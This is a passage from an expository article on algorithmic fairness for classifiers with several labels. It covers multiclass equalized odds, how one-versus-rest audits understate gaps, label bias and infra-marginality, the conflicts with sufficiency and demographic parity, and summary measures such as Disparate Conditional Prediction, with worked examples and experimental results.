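| Recalls and one-versus-rest false positive rates | classwise equality of odds (Putzel and Lee); multi-class equalized odds (Rouzot and colleagues) |

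Grazioso and colleagues are right that the 2016 definition covers every cell. But there is a reason to call equal recalls "equalized odds", because the two conditions are equivalent when there are only two labels. The more common name, "multiclass equal opportunity", understates the requirement. The 2016 version of equal opportunity constrains the recall for only one of the two labels, so a requirement that constrains both is already stronger. "Diagonal equality" avoids both problems. A claim that a classifier with many labels satisfies "equalized odds" means little without the formula.

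### How much one-versus-rest checks miss

Many auditors still reduce a problem with several labels to yes/no questions, because most fairness software and published measures assume two labels. Grazioso and colleagues tested how this affects the results. They trained random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, on two data sets and averaged the results over ten splits into training and test data.

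One data set was their three-label version of Adult, the census data already mentioned. Its labels are low income with less schooling (39% of people), low income with more schooling (36%) and high income, meaning more than $50,000 a year (25%). They removed income and all education variables from the inputs so that the model couldn't get the label directly from them. The other data set covers university students, of whom 32% dropped out, 18% were still enrolled and 50% graduated.

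For each model, they computed the largest gap between any two groups in any cell of the confusion matrix. Using the same predictions, they then singled out one label, merged the other two, and computed the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

| Data and protected attribute | Largest gap in any cell | Low income, less schooling / dropped out | Low income, more schooling / enrolled | High income / graduated |
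|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.334 | 0.091 | 0.334 | 0.178 |
| Adult, race (White or not) | 0.119 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.102 |
| Students, gender | 0.149 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| Students, gender and international status | 0.614 | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.398 |

For sex in the Adult data, an auditor could report a gap of 9, 18 or 33 percentage points for the same predictions, depending on which label they checked. The largest figure, for low income with more schooling, matches the gap under full equalized odds to four decimal places. The largest gap is therefore almost certainly in the recall for that label, since a false positive rate averages two cells of the confusion matrix and would match only by coincidence. Here an auditor would have found the full gap either by checking all three labels and keeping the worst result or by checking only diagonal equality.

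In the student data, the largest gap from the three one-versus-rest checks is still smaller than the gap from the full measure. For gender, the gaps are 0.117 and 0.149. Some of the difference probably comes from specific errors, which one-versus-rest checks average together. Some may come from how the figures are calculated, because the label with the largest gap can change between test splits, and the full measure uses the largest gap in each split.

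Grazioso and colleagues report 27 comparisons of this kind for equalized odds, including some in which they added synthetic student records to balance the training data. The one-versus-rest figure was lower than the full gap in 26 of them and equal in one. A one-versus-rest check can show a gap where equalized odds actually holds if base rates differ, but in these data it mostly understated the gap.

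Checking one label at a time can also exaggerate differences in other measures. If the auditor merges the two low-income labels and checks only whether the Adult model recognizes high incomes, the difference in accuracy between women and men rises from 3.7 to 12.5 percentage points. Confusions between the merged labels no longer count as errors, which evidently raises accuracy more for one sex than for the other.

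Grazioso and colleagues also trained a separate yes/no model for each label. For sex in the Adult data, these models had gaps of 0.070, 0.336 and 0.156, close to the one-versus-rest figures for the original model. But this method tests different classifiers from the one that will sort people into three categories, and they may make different errors. For international status in the student data, the yes/no model for "enrolled" had a gap of 0.428, compared with 0.263 for the three-label model's predictions grouped as "enrolled" or "not enrolled".

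The largest figures need the most caution, because international men make up only 0.68% of the students. Each test split contains very few of them, spread over three true labels, so one or two students can move a cell by tens of percentage points. Chance may account for much of the full gap of 0.614 for gender and international status, and of the 0.900 that Grazioso and colleagues found after adding synthetic records to the training data.

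## What the criterion demands, and the case against it

Weaker checks fall short of full multiclass equalized odds, but that is a defect only if there is a good reason for every group to have the same confusion matrix. The usual reason is an argument with three premises:

1. The recorded true labels are right.
2. People with the same true label have the same claim to be classified correctly.
3. Every kind of mistake matters.

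If all three hold, the rate of each kind of mistake should not depend on a person's group. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, says the appeal is that mistakes "do not disproportionately impact any group".

The argument is based on the point of view of the person being classified. Grazioso and colleagues contrast this with sufficiency, a criterion based on the decision maker's point of view.

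### Are the recorded labels right?

Suppose doctors have recorded 16% of women's heart attacks as anxiety attacks and 4% as strokes, while for men they recorded 4% as anxiety attacks and 16% as strokes. All other records are correct. A tool that reproduces these records perfectly has 100% recall for every label in both groups, so it satisfies multiclass equalized odds. But it labels women's actual heart attacks as anxiety attacks four times as often as men's. An audit that checks the tool against these records can't detect the disparity because the records contain the same mistakes.

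Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this *label bias* and think it may be the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Their main example is criminal justice, where a model should predict who will commit a crime but the data show only who was arrested or convicted. Among people who commit drug crimes in the United States, police are substantially more likely to arrest those who are Black or Hispanic than those who are white. A model that predicts drug arrests equally well for every group still overstates how often Black and Hispanic people offend relative to white people.

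The true label can also go unobserved. Nobody knows whether a defendant whom the judge detained would have committed a crime if released. Triage has a similar problem when the true label depends on the care a patient received, because a patient who needed an intervention but never got one may then be recorded as less urgent.

Defenders can reply that label bias is just as bad for most of the alternatives. Grazioso and colleagues note that a perfect copy of the recorded labels also satisfies sufficiency, and the same is true of equal accuracy. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it ignores true labels, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives this as a reason many legal and professional frameworks use it. But for the same reason, demographic parity can't detect whether a tool is missing one group's heart attacks.

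Another reply is to choose labels that are harder to distort. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes is consistent with reports from victims and from offenders themselves, and that a missed loan payment is exactly what a lender wants to predict. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) proposes a criterion based on the quantity that the labels are supposed to measure. This would solve the problem in principle, but that quantity often can't be observed. The case for equalized odds is therefore much stronger for loan defaults than for drug arrests.

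### Do people with the same true label have the same claim?

When a tool makes a prediction, the decision maker doesn't yet know the true label and has only evidence, such as symptoms or a criminal record. People with different true labels can present the same evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel think fairness usually means treating people with similar risks similarly, and doing so can conflict with equalized odds even when the labels are all correct.

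Suppose a tool sees only a patient's main symptom and assigns the most probable condition. Each symptom means the same thing for women and men, but some symptoms are more common in one sex. (The numbers are invented.)

| Main symptom | Chance of heart attack | Chance of stroke | Chance of anxiety attack | Tool's label | Women, per 100 | Men, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 80% | 5% | 15% | heart attack | 40 | 60 |
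| Slurred speech | 5% | 85% | 10% | stroke | 20 | 20 |
| Racing heart | 20% | 5% | 75% | anxiety attack | 40 | 20 |

Of 100 women, 32 + 1 + 8 = 41 have heart attacks, and the tool labels 8 of them (20%) as anxiety attacks. Of 100 men, 48 + 1 + 4 = 53 have heart attacks, and the tool labels 4 of them (8%) as anxiety attacks. The tool applies one rule to everybody and its probabilities are correct, but it fails multiclass equalized odds. To make these rates equal without new information, it would have to treat some women differently from men with the same symptom.

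Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. On this view, a fair rule applies the same standard at the margin, the point where the decision changes. But an error rate averages over everyone on one side of that point, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group.

With two possible decisions, the standard is a risk threshold. If the burden of a diabetes test, in money and inconvenience, is c, and early treatment is worth b to a patient who has diabetes, then a patient with risk r gains from the test on average when r × b > c, or r > c/b. If b is 50 times c, everyone with a risk above 2% should take the test.

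In a 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues used a 1.5% threshold on estimated risk to recommend diabetes tests in a sample of about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had diabetes. Among those without it, 79% of the Asian Americans and 67% of the White Americans were above the threshold. Equal false positive rates would require testing some people with lower risks while leaving out others with higher risks, which benefits nobody because tests aren't scarce here.

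They also prove that if risk varies continuously within each group, the best policy has unequal false positive rates for almost every combination of risk distributions. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if one draws the distributions at random from any smooth range of possibilities. The theorem covers two-way decisions and exact equality, and it doesn't establish how large the gap will be. An auditor who tolerates small gaps might therefore pass some optimal policies.

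Forcing the rates to be equal can do harm. In records from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk. They calculate that the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates uses thresholds of 17% and 31%. The 17% threshold must be the one for white defendants, although the 2018 text gives it to Black defendants, because a lower threshold for Black defendants would raise a false positive rate that was already the higher of the two. Judges would then detain some white defendants whom they ought to release, and release some Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31%. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if most violence happens within communities, Black communities would bear most of the harm from those releases.

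A group's false positive rate can fall when its treatment gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start charging many Black people with minor drug crimes, and that judges release these defendants because they pose little risk of violence. If judges had been detaining 300 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, then adding 500 released defendants who also would not reoffend would lower the false positive rate from 30% to 20%, although judges would still detain the same 300 people.

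#### What defenders can say

How risk is distributed in a group depends partly on what the designer measures. In the heart attack example, a blood test that separated heart attacks from anxiety attacks would bring both error rates close to zero and close the gap between men and women without treating anyone differently because of sex. Hardt and colleagues argued that equalized odds encourages this kind of improvement by giving decision makers a reason to collect better data.

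Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that unequal error rates don't show that the data are worse for one group. In Broward County, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. One could equalize the false positive rates by making the scores for Black defendants less accurate, until the 76% fell to 57%, barely better than chance.

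This example is a convincing argument against requiring only equal false positive rates, but a weaker one against equalized odds, which also requires equal true positive rates. With scores barely better than chance, the tool would flag Black reoffenders only slightly more often than Black non-reoffenders. Its true positive rate for Black defendants would probably be well below the rate for white defendants, so the degraded tool would fail to satisfy equalized odds.

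A single threshold can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk only from an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default equally often, the scores are accurate on average for both groups, and the bank can apply the same threshold to everyone while rejecting nearly all Black applicants. They would require the bank to use all the relevant information. An outsider may not know what information the bank ignored, but comparing true positive rates would show that it rejects a far larger share of Black applicants who would have repaid than of white applicants who would have repaid.

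Philosophers have debated whether fairness requires equal error rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines using the known bias of each person's coin to predict whether it will land heads. The predictions seem perfectly fair, but they violate most of the statistical criteria if the coins' biases differ between groups. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria aren't necessary for fairness in every system, but holds that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Real systems don't have access to each person's exact odds.

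Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* suggests a middle position, treating the criteria as evidence of bias rather than as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. European Union law already treats statistics similarly. Grazioso and colleagues explain that a statistical disparity doesn't prove discrimination, but may be enough to require the defendant to show there was none. A bill proposed in Idaho in 2019, which never passed, would instead have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. Infra-marginality is a serious problem for such a requirement, but unequal error rates are still useful as a reason to investigate.

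### Does every mistake matter?

Multiclass equalized odds treats a 10-point gap between groups in how often heart attacks are mistaken for anxiety the same as a 10-point gap in how often anxiety attacks are mistaken for strokes. It seems odd for a fairness criterion to ignore that the first gap could lead to deaths, while the second mostly leads to unnecessary scans.

The best reason to compare every cell is that people may disagree about how harmful each mistake is. If heart attack patients in two groups have the same chance of each label, their expected harm is equal however the mistakes are weighted. If even one mistake is more likely in one group, someone who thinks only that mistake is harmful will find that group worse off. Matching every cell is therefore equivalent to equalizing expected harm, for each true label, under every possible weighting.

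When people agree on how to weight the errors, it is enough to require that the average harm for each true label be the same in every group. Suppose that mistaking a heart attack for anxiety does 10 units of harm and mistaking it for a stroke does 2. With the biased error rates from the earlier examples, women with heart attacks suffer 0.16 × 10 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.68 units on average, and men with heart attacks suffer 0.04 × 10 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.72. Requiring equal averages imposes only one equality per true label for each pair of groups. Merging harmless confusions is a simpler way to use judgments about harm.

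Both approaches assume that a given mistake harms every group equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel note, for example, that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children. If one group has more single parents, equal rates of wrongful detention will harm that group more.

The criterion also ignores the overall error rate, so a tool that gives every patient the same label satisfies it. Defenders can fairly answer that equalized odds is only meant to limit differences between groups. But a designer can meet it by making the tool worse for the group it served best.

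### The conflict with sufficiency

The best-known dispute about equalized odds concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true, because a classifier usually cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups whose base rates differ.

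Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out the connection for two labels. In terms of the earlier triage tool,

odds that a flagged patient is urgent = (TPR / FPR) × odds that any patient in the group is urgent.

The tool has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so the first factor is 8. In the group where 20% of patients are urgent, the odds are 8 × 0.25 = 2 to 1, and 67% of flagged patients are urgent. In the group where 50% are urgent, the odds are 8 to 1, and the share is 89%. Any classifier with the same nonzero true and false positive rates in both groups will have a gap like this if the base rates differ.

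Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. They required calibration, meaning that in every group, 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, turn out positive. They also required the average score of truly positive people, s, and the average score of truly negative people, t, to be the same in every group. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so p × s + (1 − p) × t = p, which gives t = (1 − s) × p / (1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same s and t only if s = 1 and t = 0, which means the scores are perfect. *Maximal fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) summarizes the requirements as compatible only with equal base rates or perfect prediction.

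Grazioso and colleagues extend the conflict to any number of labels. Suppose that all groups share a confusion matrix and that predictions are also equally reliable in every group. By Bayes' rule, the share of people in group a with predicted label z who truly have label y is

P(Y = y | Ŷ = z, A = a) = P(Ŷ = z | Y = y) × P(Y = y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = z | A = a).

Sufficiency requires this to equal the same expression for the whole population. The factor P(Ŷ = z | Y = y) appears on both sides, so it cancels if it isn't zero, leaving

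P(Y = y | A = a) / P(Y = y) = P(Ŷ = z | A = a) / P(Ŷ = z).

The right side doesn't depend on y, so if heart attacks are 1.2 times as common in group a as in the population, strokes and anxiety attacks must be 1.2 times as common too. But the shares of all the diagnoses add up to 100% both in group a and in the population, so the ratio can only be 1, and group a must have the same base rates as everyone else.

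The proof needs a label z that some members of group a receive, and that people with each true label have some chance of receiving. Any tool with no zeros in its confusion matrix meets this condition. If no such label exists, the two criteria can sometimes hold together even though the classifier makes mistakes and base rates differ. Suppose that a tool, unlike most real tools, always recognizes anxiety attacks and never mistakes anything else for one, but mislabels 20% of heart attacks as strokes and 20% of strokes as heart attacks. The base rates for heart attack, stroke and anxiety are 30%, 30% and 40% in one group and 40%, 40% and 20% in the other. "Heart attack" and "stroke" labels are then each right 80% of the time in both groups, and "anxiety" labels are always right. This works because the groups have the same ratio of heart attacks to strokes, the only conditions the tool confuses.

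Two arguments favor equalized odds when the criteria conflict. Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. But a doctor who acts on a "heart attack" label needs to know how likely a heart attack is. If the label implies a 67% chance for one patient and 89% for another, the doctor should probably take the patient's group into account.

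Others have looked for a weaker criterion to pair with equalized odds. Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration and requires the difference between groups' average scores to match the difference in their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also conflicts with equalized odds, except in trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a different relaxation of calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel are less troubled by the impossibility results because they think the conflicting criteria are all flawed, so it matters little that a tool can't meet them together.

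### When demographic parity and equalized odds can coexist

With two labels, the relationship between equalized odds and demographic parity is simple. McNamara proves that if two groups have the same true and false positive rates, then

difference in shares flagged = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

For the triage tool this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which matches the difference between the 24% and 45% of patients it flags in the two groups. An imperfect but useful classifier that satisfies equalized odds therefore always shrinks the difference between groups without removing it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) likewise shows that the gap in predictions can't exceed the gap in base rates. McNamara's formula also explains the earlier result that, with unequal base rates, both criteria hold only when TPR = FPR, which means the predictions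 carry no information about the true labels.

With three or more labels, Grazioso and colleagues prove that an informative classifier can satisfy both criteria. Suppose both groups share this confusion matrix:

| | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True label 1** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **True label 2** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **True label 3** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The base rates are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in group A and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) in group B. The share of each group that receives label 1 is

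- group A: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38
- group B: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.38

The same calculation gives 0.34 for label 2 and 0.28 for label 3 in both groups. So the classifier satisfies both demographic parity and multiclass equalized odds, although the groups have different base rates. It is also informative, since 84% of the people with predicted label 1 have that label, compared with 40% of people overall.

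The two criteria coexist here because the groups differ only in how common labels 2 and 3 are, and the classifier treats people with those two labels identically. In general, write the shared confusion matrix as M and the groups' base rates as row vectors p and q. The predicted shares are then pM and qM, so demographic parity requires

(p − q)M = 0.

The vectors that M maps to zero form its *null space* (here the left null space, because true labels are in rows). In the example, p − q = (0, 0.2, −0.2), and multiplying it by M gives 0.2 times the second row minus 0.2 times the third. Those rows are identical, so the result is zero.

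A nonzero vector of this kind exists only if some row of M is a weighted combination of the others. The *rank* of M is the number of rows left after removing these redundant ones, so it must be less than the number of labels, k. If the rank is 1, all the rows are identical and the predictions are uninformative. The criteria can therefore hold together for an informative classifier only if the rank is between 2 and k − 1. No such rank exists with two labels, so the criteria always conflict in that case when base rates differ.

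Groups with different base rates can receive the same shares of predictions even if no two rows of their shared confusion matrix are identical. If the rows are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the middle row is the average of the other two. Groups with base rates of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) then both receive predictions in the shares (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). The second group has more people in the middle, but the classifier assigns 90% of them to the extremes, split equally.

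Grazioso and colleagues expect coexistence to be exceedingly rare in practice. Differences in base rates come from the population, while the confusion matrix depends on the model, its training and even the random numbers used to start the training, and nothing normally aligns the two. Coexistence is even harder to achieve with more groups, because every difference in base rates has to lie in the same null space. With three labels and a rank of 2, that space is a line, so the base rates of all 51 US jurisdictions would have to differ along that line.

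Near parity is probably more common than exact parity. If the third row of the worked example changes to (0.1, 0.49, 0.41), the predicted shares are no longer equal, but they differ by only 0.2 percentage points. This can happen whenever groups differ mainly in how common certain labels are, and the classifier can hardly tell those labels apart. Sufficiency still fails badly in the original example, where 59% of the people with predicted label 2 truly have it in group A, compared with 29% in group B. If label 2 is a mild illness and label 3 a serious one, group B has twice as many serious cases as group A, yet the classifier gives both groups the same mix of labels.

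## Measuring how far a classifier departs from the criterion

Hardly any real classifier gives every group exactly the same confusion matrix. With five labels and 51 groups, an auditor can't tell from a list of all 1,000 independent differences whether a new version of a classifier is better than the old one. Auditors therefore condense the differences into a single number. Sabato and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on how to do this, even for two labels, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

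Suppose an auditor is comparing two diagnostic tools and knows every group's confusion matrix exactly, so there is none of the sampling noise that inflates these numbers when groups are small. The original tool, from the earlier examples, has errors that differ between women and men only for heart attacks. The rival tool's errors differ only for strokes. As before, each sex has 200 people with heart attacks, 100 with strokes and 700 with anxiety attacks. The table shows only the rows that differ between the sexes.

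| Tool and true label | Group | Predicted heart attack | Predicted stroke | Predicted anxiety attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, heart attack | Women | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Original tool, heart attack | Men | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Rival tool, stroke | Women | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Rival tool, stroke | Men | 5% | 90% | 5% |

### Gaps

The simplest measure is the *largest gap* between groups in any cell of the confusion matrix, which is 12 percentage points for the original tool and 20 for the rival. Grazioso and colleagues' software library, FairMetrics, computes this gap, and the user chooses how large a gap to tolerate.

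Grazioso and colleagues justify taking the maximum with John Rawls's idea that one should judge a system by how it treats the most disadvantaged group. That idea supports the choice only loosely, because a gap measures the difference between two groups, not how well the worse-off group fares. A developer could close the rival tool's gap by making it recognize men's strokes as poorly as it recognizes women's.

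Another measure is the average gap over all cells. The original tool has gaps of 12 points in two of its nine cells, so its average is 2.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the rival.

Holistic AI's software library offers several averages of this kind. Its function *holisticai.bias.metrics.multiclass_equality_of_opp* compares whole confusion matrices. The documentation calls the distance between two matrices a "mean absolute deviation" and gives an example with ten people in three groups, for which the function returns 0.796. One can reproduce this value exactly by taking half the sum of the absolute differences in each row, averaging over the true labels, and then averaging over all pairs of groups. If a group has no people with a given true label, that row has to be filled with equal shares of one third, so part of the 0.796 comes from these filled-in shares rather than from data.

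By this calculation the original tool scores 0.12 / 3 = 0.04 and the rival 0.20 / 3 = 0.07. Holistic AI considers values below 0.1 fair, so both tools pass. The fixed threshold becomes more lenient as the number of labels grows, because the calculation divides a disparity in one row by the number of rows. Suppose there are eleven labels, and for one true label the classifier is always right in one group and always gives the same wrong label in the other. If the other ten rows match, the score is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the classifier still passes.

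Averaging over pairs of groups has a similar effect. With 51 groups there are 1,275 pairs, and each group belongs to 50 of them. If 50 groups share a matrix and the other group's matrix is at the maximum distance of 1 from it, the average distance is 50/1,275, or about 0.04. Holistic AI also lets the user take the largest distance between any two groups, which avoids this problem.

Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.multiclass_average_odds* loses more information because it averages the rows of each group's matrix into a single row before comparing the groups, so opposite differences can cancel. The earlier tool that satisfied the classwise version of equalized odds made different errors for women and men, but the function returns zero for it because every column of both matrices averages one third. A third function, *holisticai.bias.metrics.multiclass_true_rates*, compares only the recalls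 and returns zero for both that tool and the original one.

### Ratios

A one-point gap may be trivial if the rates are 50% and 51%, but not if they are 1% and 2%. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* therefore divides each group's rate by the rate for the whole population, and requires the result to be within some tolerance α of 1 in every cell. With the original tool, 10% of all heart attack patients get the label "anxiety attack". The rate is 16% for women and 4% for men, each 60% away from the overall rate, so α must be at least 0.6. The rival tool does better by this measure, with an α of 0.5, because 15% of women with strokes get the label "anxiety attack", compared with 10% of all stroke patients.

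In their 2022 preprint, Sabato and colleagues object that ratios have no upper limit and can become meaninglessly large when one of the rates is close to zero. If a classifier makes some mistake for one person in 100,000 in one group and one in 1,000 in another, the ratio is 100, although the mistake is rare in both. Comparing each group with the population instead of with other groups limits the ratio. A group that makes up 2% of the people with a given true label can have at most 50 times the population's rate. But this limit depends on the group's size, so a tolerance that is strict for one attribute may be loose for another.

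The preprint objects to differences because they are close to zero for any reasonable classifier when a label is rare. This is true of false alarms. If a tool wrongly tells 2% of healthy people in one group and 1% in another that they have a rare disease, the gap is only one percentage point. But the gap in missed cases can still be large, because each row of a confusion matrix is divided by its own total. If the tool misses the disease in 40% of the patients in one group and 20% in the other, the gap is 20 points however rare the disease is.

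### Disparate conditional prediction

In 2020, Sabato and Yom-Tov proposed a different kind of measure for two labels, *Disparate Conditional Prediction* (DCP). It is the smallest fraction of the population whose predictions must depart from a common baseline to explain the differences between groups. Sabato and colleagues extended it to any number of labels.

The baseline is an imaginary confusion matrix that applies to everyone. For each group and true label, the actual row is then a mixture:

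group row = (1 − η) × baseline row + η × remainder row.

A share 1 − η of these people get predictions at the baseline rates, and the remaining share η get predictions at rates that can differ by group. If the group's row equals the baseline row, η is zero.

For example, suppose the baseline row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the group's row is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The group gets the first label less often than the baseline does, and the remainder can't contribute a negative number of people. So (1 − η) × 0.7 can be at most 0.6, which means η is at least 1 − 0.6/0.7 = 1/7, or about 14%.

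A remainder of 1/7 is also enough. Of 700 people in the group, 600 follow the baseline and the other 100 don't.

| | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 people at the baseline rates | 420 | 120 | 60 |
| 100 people in the remainder | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| **All 700** | **420** | **140** | **140** |

The totals are 60%, 20% and 20% of 700, as required. In general, the smallest possible remainder is

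η = 1 − the smallest value of (group's rate / baseline rate) in any cell of the row,

leaving out cells where the baseline rate is zero.

Sabato and colleagues write the formula differently. For a cell with baseline rate b and group rate g, they define the required remainder as 1 − g/b if g is below b, 1 − (1 − g)/(1 − b) if g is above b, and zero if they are equal. The remainder for the row is the largest value among its cells. In the example, the third cell's value is 1 − 0.8/0.9 = 1/9, which is less than the first cell's 1/7. Cells where the group rate is above the baseline never change the result for a whole row, because some other cell must then fall short by at least as large a proportion. They matter only when a single cell is considered alone, as in the lower bound described below.

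Nobody observes the baseline, so DCP uses whichever one gives the smallest total:

DCP = Σ min Σ P(A = a, Y = y) × η(a, y),

where the outer sum runs over the true labels y, the minimum is over all possible baseline rows for that label, and the inner sum runs over the groups a. The weight P(A = a, Y = y) is the share of the whole population that belongs to group a and has true label y.

For the original tool, only the heart attack row needs a remainder. If women's rates are the baseline, 75% of men with heart attacks depart from it, because men get the label "anxiety attack" only a quarter as often as women. The best baseline is about 90.9% heart attack, 4.5% stroke and 4.5% anxiety attack, with a remainder of 12% for each sex. That remainder is 48 of the 400 heart attack patients, so DCP is 48 out of 2,000 people, or 2.4%.

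For the rival tool, the best baseline for strokes is the men's row. No men depart from it, and the remainder for women is 1 − 70/90, or about 22%. About 22 of the 100 women with strokes therefore depart from the baseline, so DCP is 1.1%.

| Measure | Original tool | Rival tool | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 12 points | 20 points | rival |
| Average gap over all cells | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | rival |
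| Largest relative deviation from the population's rate | 60% | 50% | original |
| DCP | 2.4% | 1.1% | original |

The original tool ranks as worse under DCP partly because heart attacks are twice as common as strokes in this population. The gap measures do not depend on how many people have each true label.

An auditor may decide that some mistakes are equivalent and merge the corresponding predicted labels. The preprint proves that merging never raises DCP, because any mixture that explains the full rows also explains the merged ones. If the hospital counts "heart attack" and "stroke" as one outcome for heart attack patients, the original tool's DCP falls from 2.4% to 1.25%. Merging can, however, raise the largest gap. If one group's rates in a row are 5 points higher in two cells and 5 points lower in two others, merging the first two doubles the gap to 10 points.

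### Calculating DCP

With two labels, each row of the baseline has only one free number, such as the recall. Between one group's rate and the next, the total remainder is a concave function of that number, so it is lowest at one of the two rates. Trying every group's rate, plus 0 and 1, is therefore enough to find the minimum. With 51 groups, this takes 53 trials per true label.

With three or more labels, the best baseline need not match any group's row. For example, the original tool's best baseline has a recall of 90.9%, while both sexes have a recall of 80%. Several numbers in each row can vary at once, and the cell that determines a group's remainder can change with them. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient way to find the exact minimum and suspect that none exists, so they calculate a lower and an upper bound.

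For the lower bound, the two-label problem "this prediction or any other" is solved exactly for each cell in a row of the confusion matrix. A group's remainder for the whole row is at least what any single cell requires, so the largest of these solutions can't exceed the row's true value. Adding the largest solutions from every row gives the lower bound. These problems merge predictions but not true labels, so differences in base rates don't distort the bound as they distort one-versus-rest checks.

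The lower bound for the rival tool is 1.1%, which equals the true value. For the original tool, it is 1.25%, about half the true value, because the bound is calculated from one cell at a time. The "stroke" cell requires a remainder for men and the "anxiety attack" cell requires one for women, but the calculation includes only one of the two.

Any baseline gives an upper bound on DCP, since DCP is the minimum over all baselines, but a good one is hard to find. Sabato and colleagues start by merging all predictions except one and solving the resulting two-label problem. They then separate the other labels one by one, each time choosing the best split while keeping the earlier choices fixed. The order of the labels affects the result, so they try ten random orders.

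They improve this starting point by solving a sequence of *linear programs*. A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. The steps are as follows.

1. Give each group a variable for its remainder, and require it to be at least as large as the remainder that each cell needs. The quantity to minimize is then a weighted sum of these variables.
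2. The only obstacle is that the required remainders are curved functions of the baseline. Replace each curve with a straight line that touches it at the current baseline.
3. Solve the resulting linear program, and move the baseline toward the solution, but only as far as actually reduces the true total.
4. Repeat until the baseline stops moving.

This ends at a baseline that small changes can't improve, but a very different baseline might be better, so the result is only an upper bound.

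### What the experiments found

Sabato and colleagues trained classifiers on US census records to predict each personal attribute with 3 to 10 values. They measured DCP with the state where a person works as the protected attribute. They used decision trees, which classify people by a sequence of simple questions; nearest-neighbor classifiers, which copy the labels of similar people; and small neural networks. The tasks with eight and nine labels gave the following results.

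| Classifier | Labels | Error rate | DCP (lower to upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 9 | 21.54% | 5.03% to 6.17% |
| Nearest neighbor | 9 | 39.56% | 7.91% to 14.09% |
| Neural network | 9 | 18.19% | 2.95% to 3.12% |
| Decision tree | 8 | 22.61% | 8.29% to 23.61% |
| Nearest neighbor | 8 | 42.67% | 7.89% to 20.45% |
| Neural network | 8 | 26.69% | 2.64% to 4.28% |

With nine labels, the ranges don't overlap, so the neural network is closest to equalized odds across states and the nearest-neighbor classifier is furthest. With eight labels, the neural network is again closest, but the ranges for the other two are too wide to rank them.

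On the census data, the upper bound was within 10% of the lower bound for 10 of the 49 classifiers. Seven of those 10 were decision trees, and none were nearest-neighbor classifiers. In the worst case, the decision tree with eight labels, the upper bound was 2.85 times the lower bound. Sabato and colleagues say that the upper bound is close to the lower bound in most cases, which is generous for these data.

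The bounds were usually tighter for records of about 3.8 million US births from 2017. Here the classifiers used facts known before labor to predict which of five types of labor, such as spontaneous or Cesarean, would follow.

| | Decision tree | Nearest neighbor | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.8% | 24.6% | 22.43% |
| DCP by mother's race | 0.65% to 1.12% | 0.61% to 0.62% | 0.58% |
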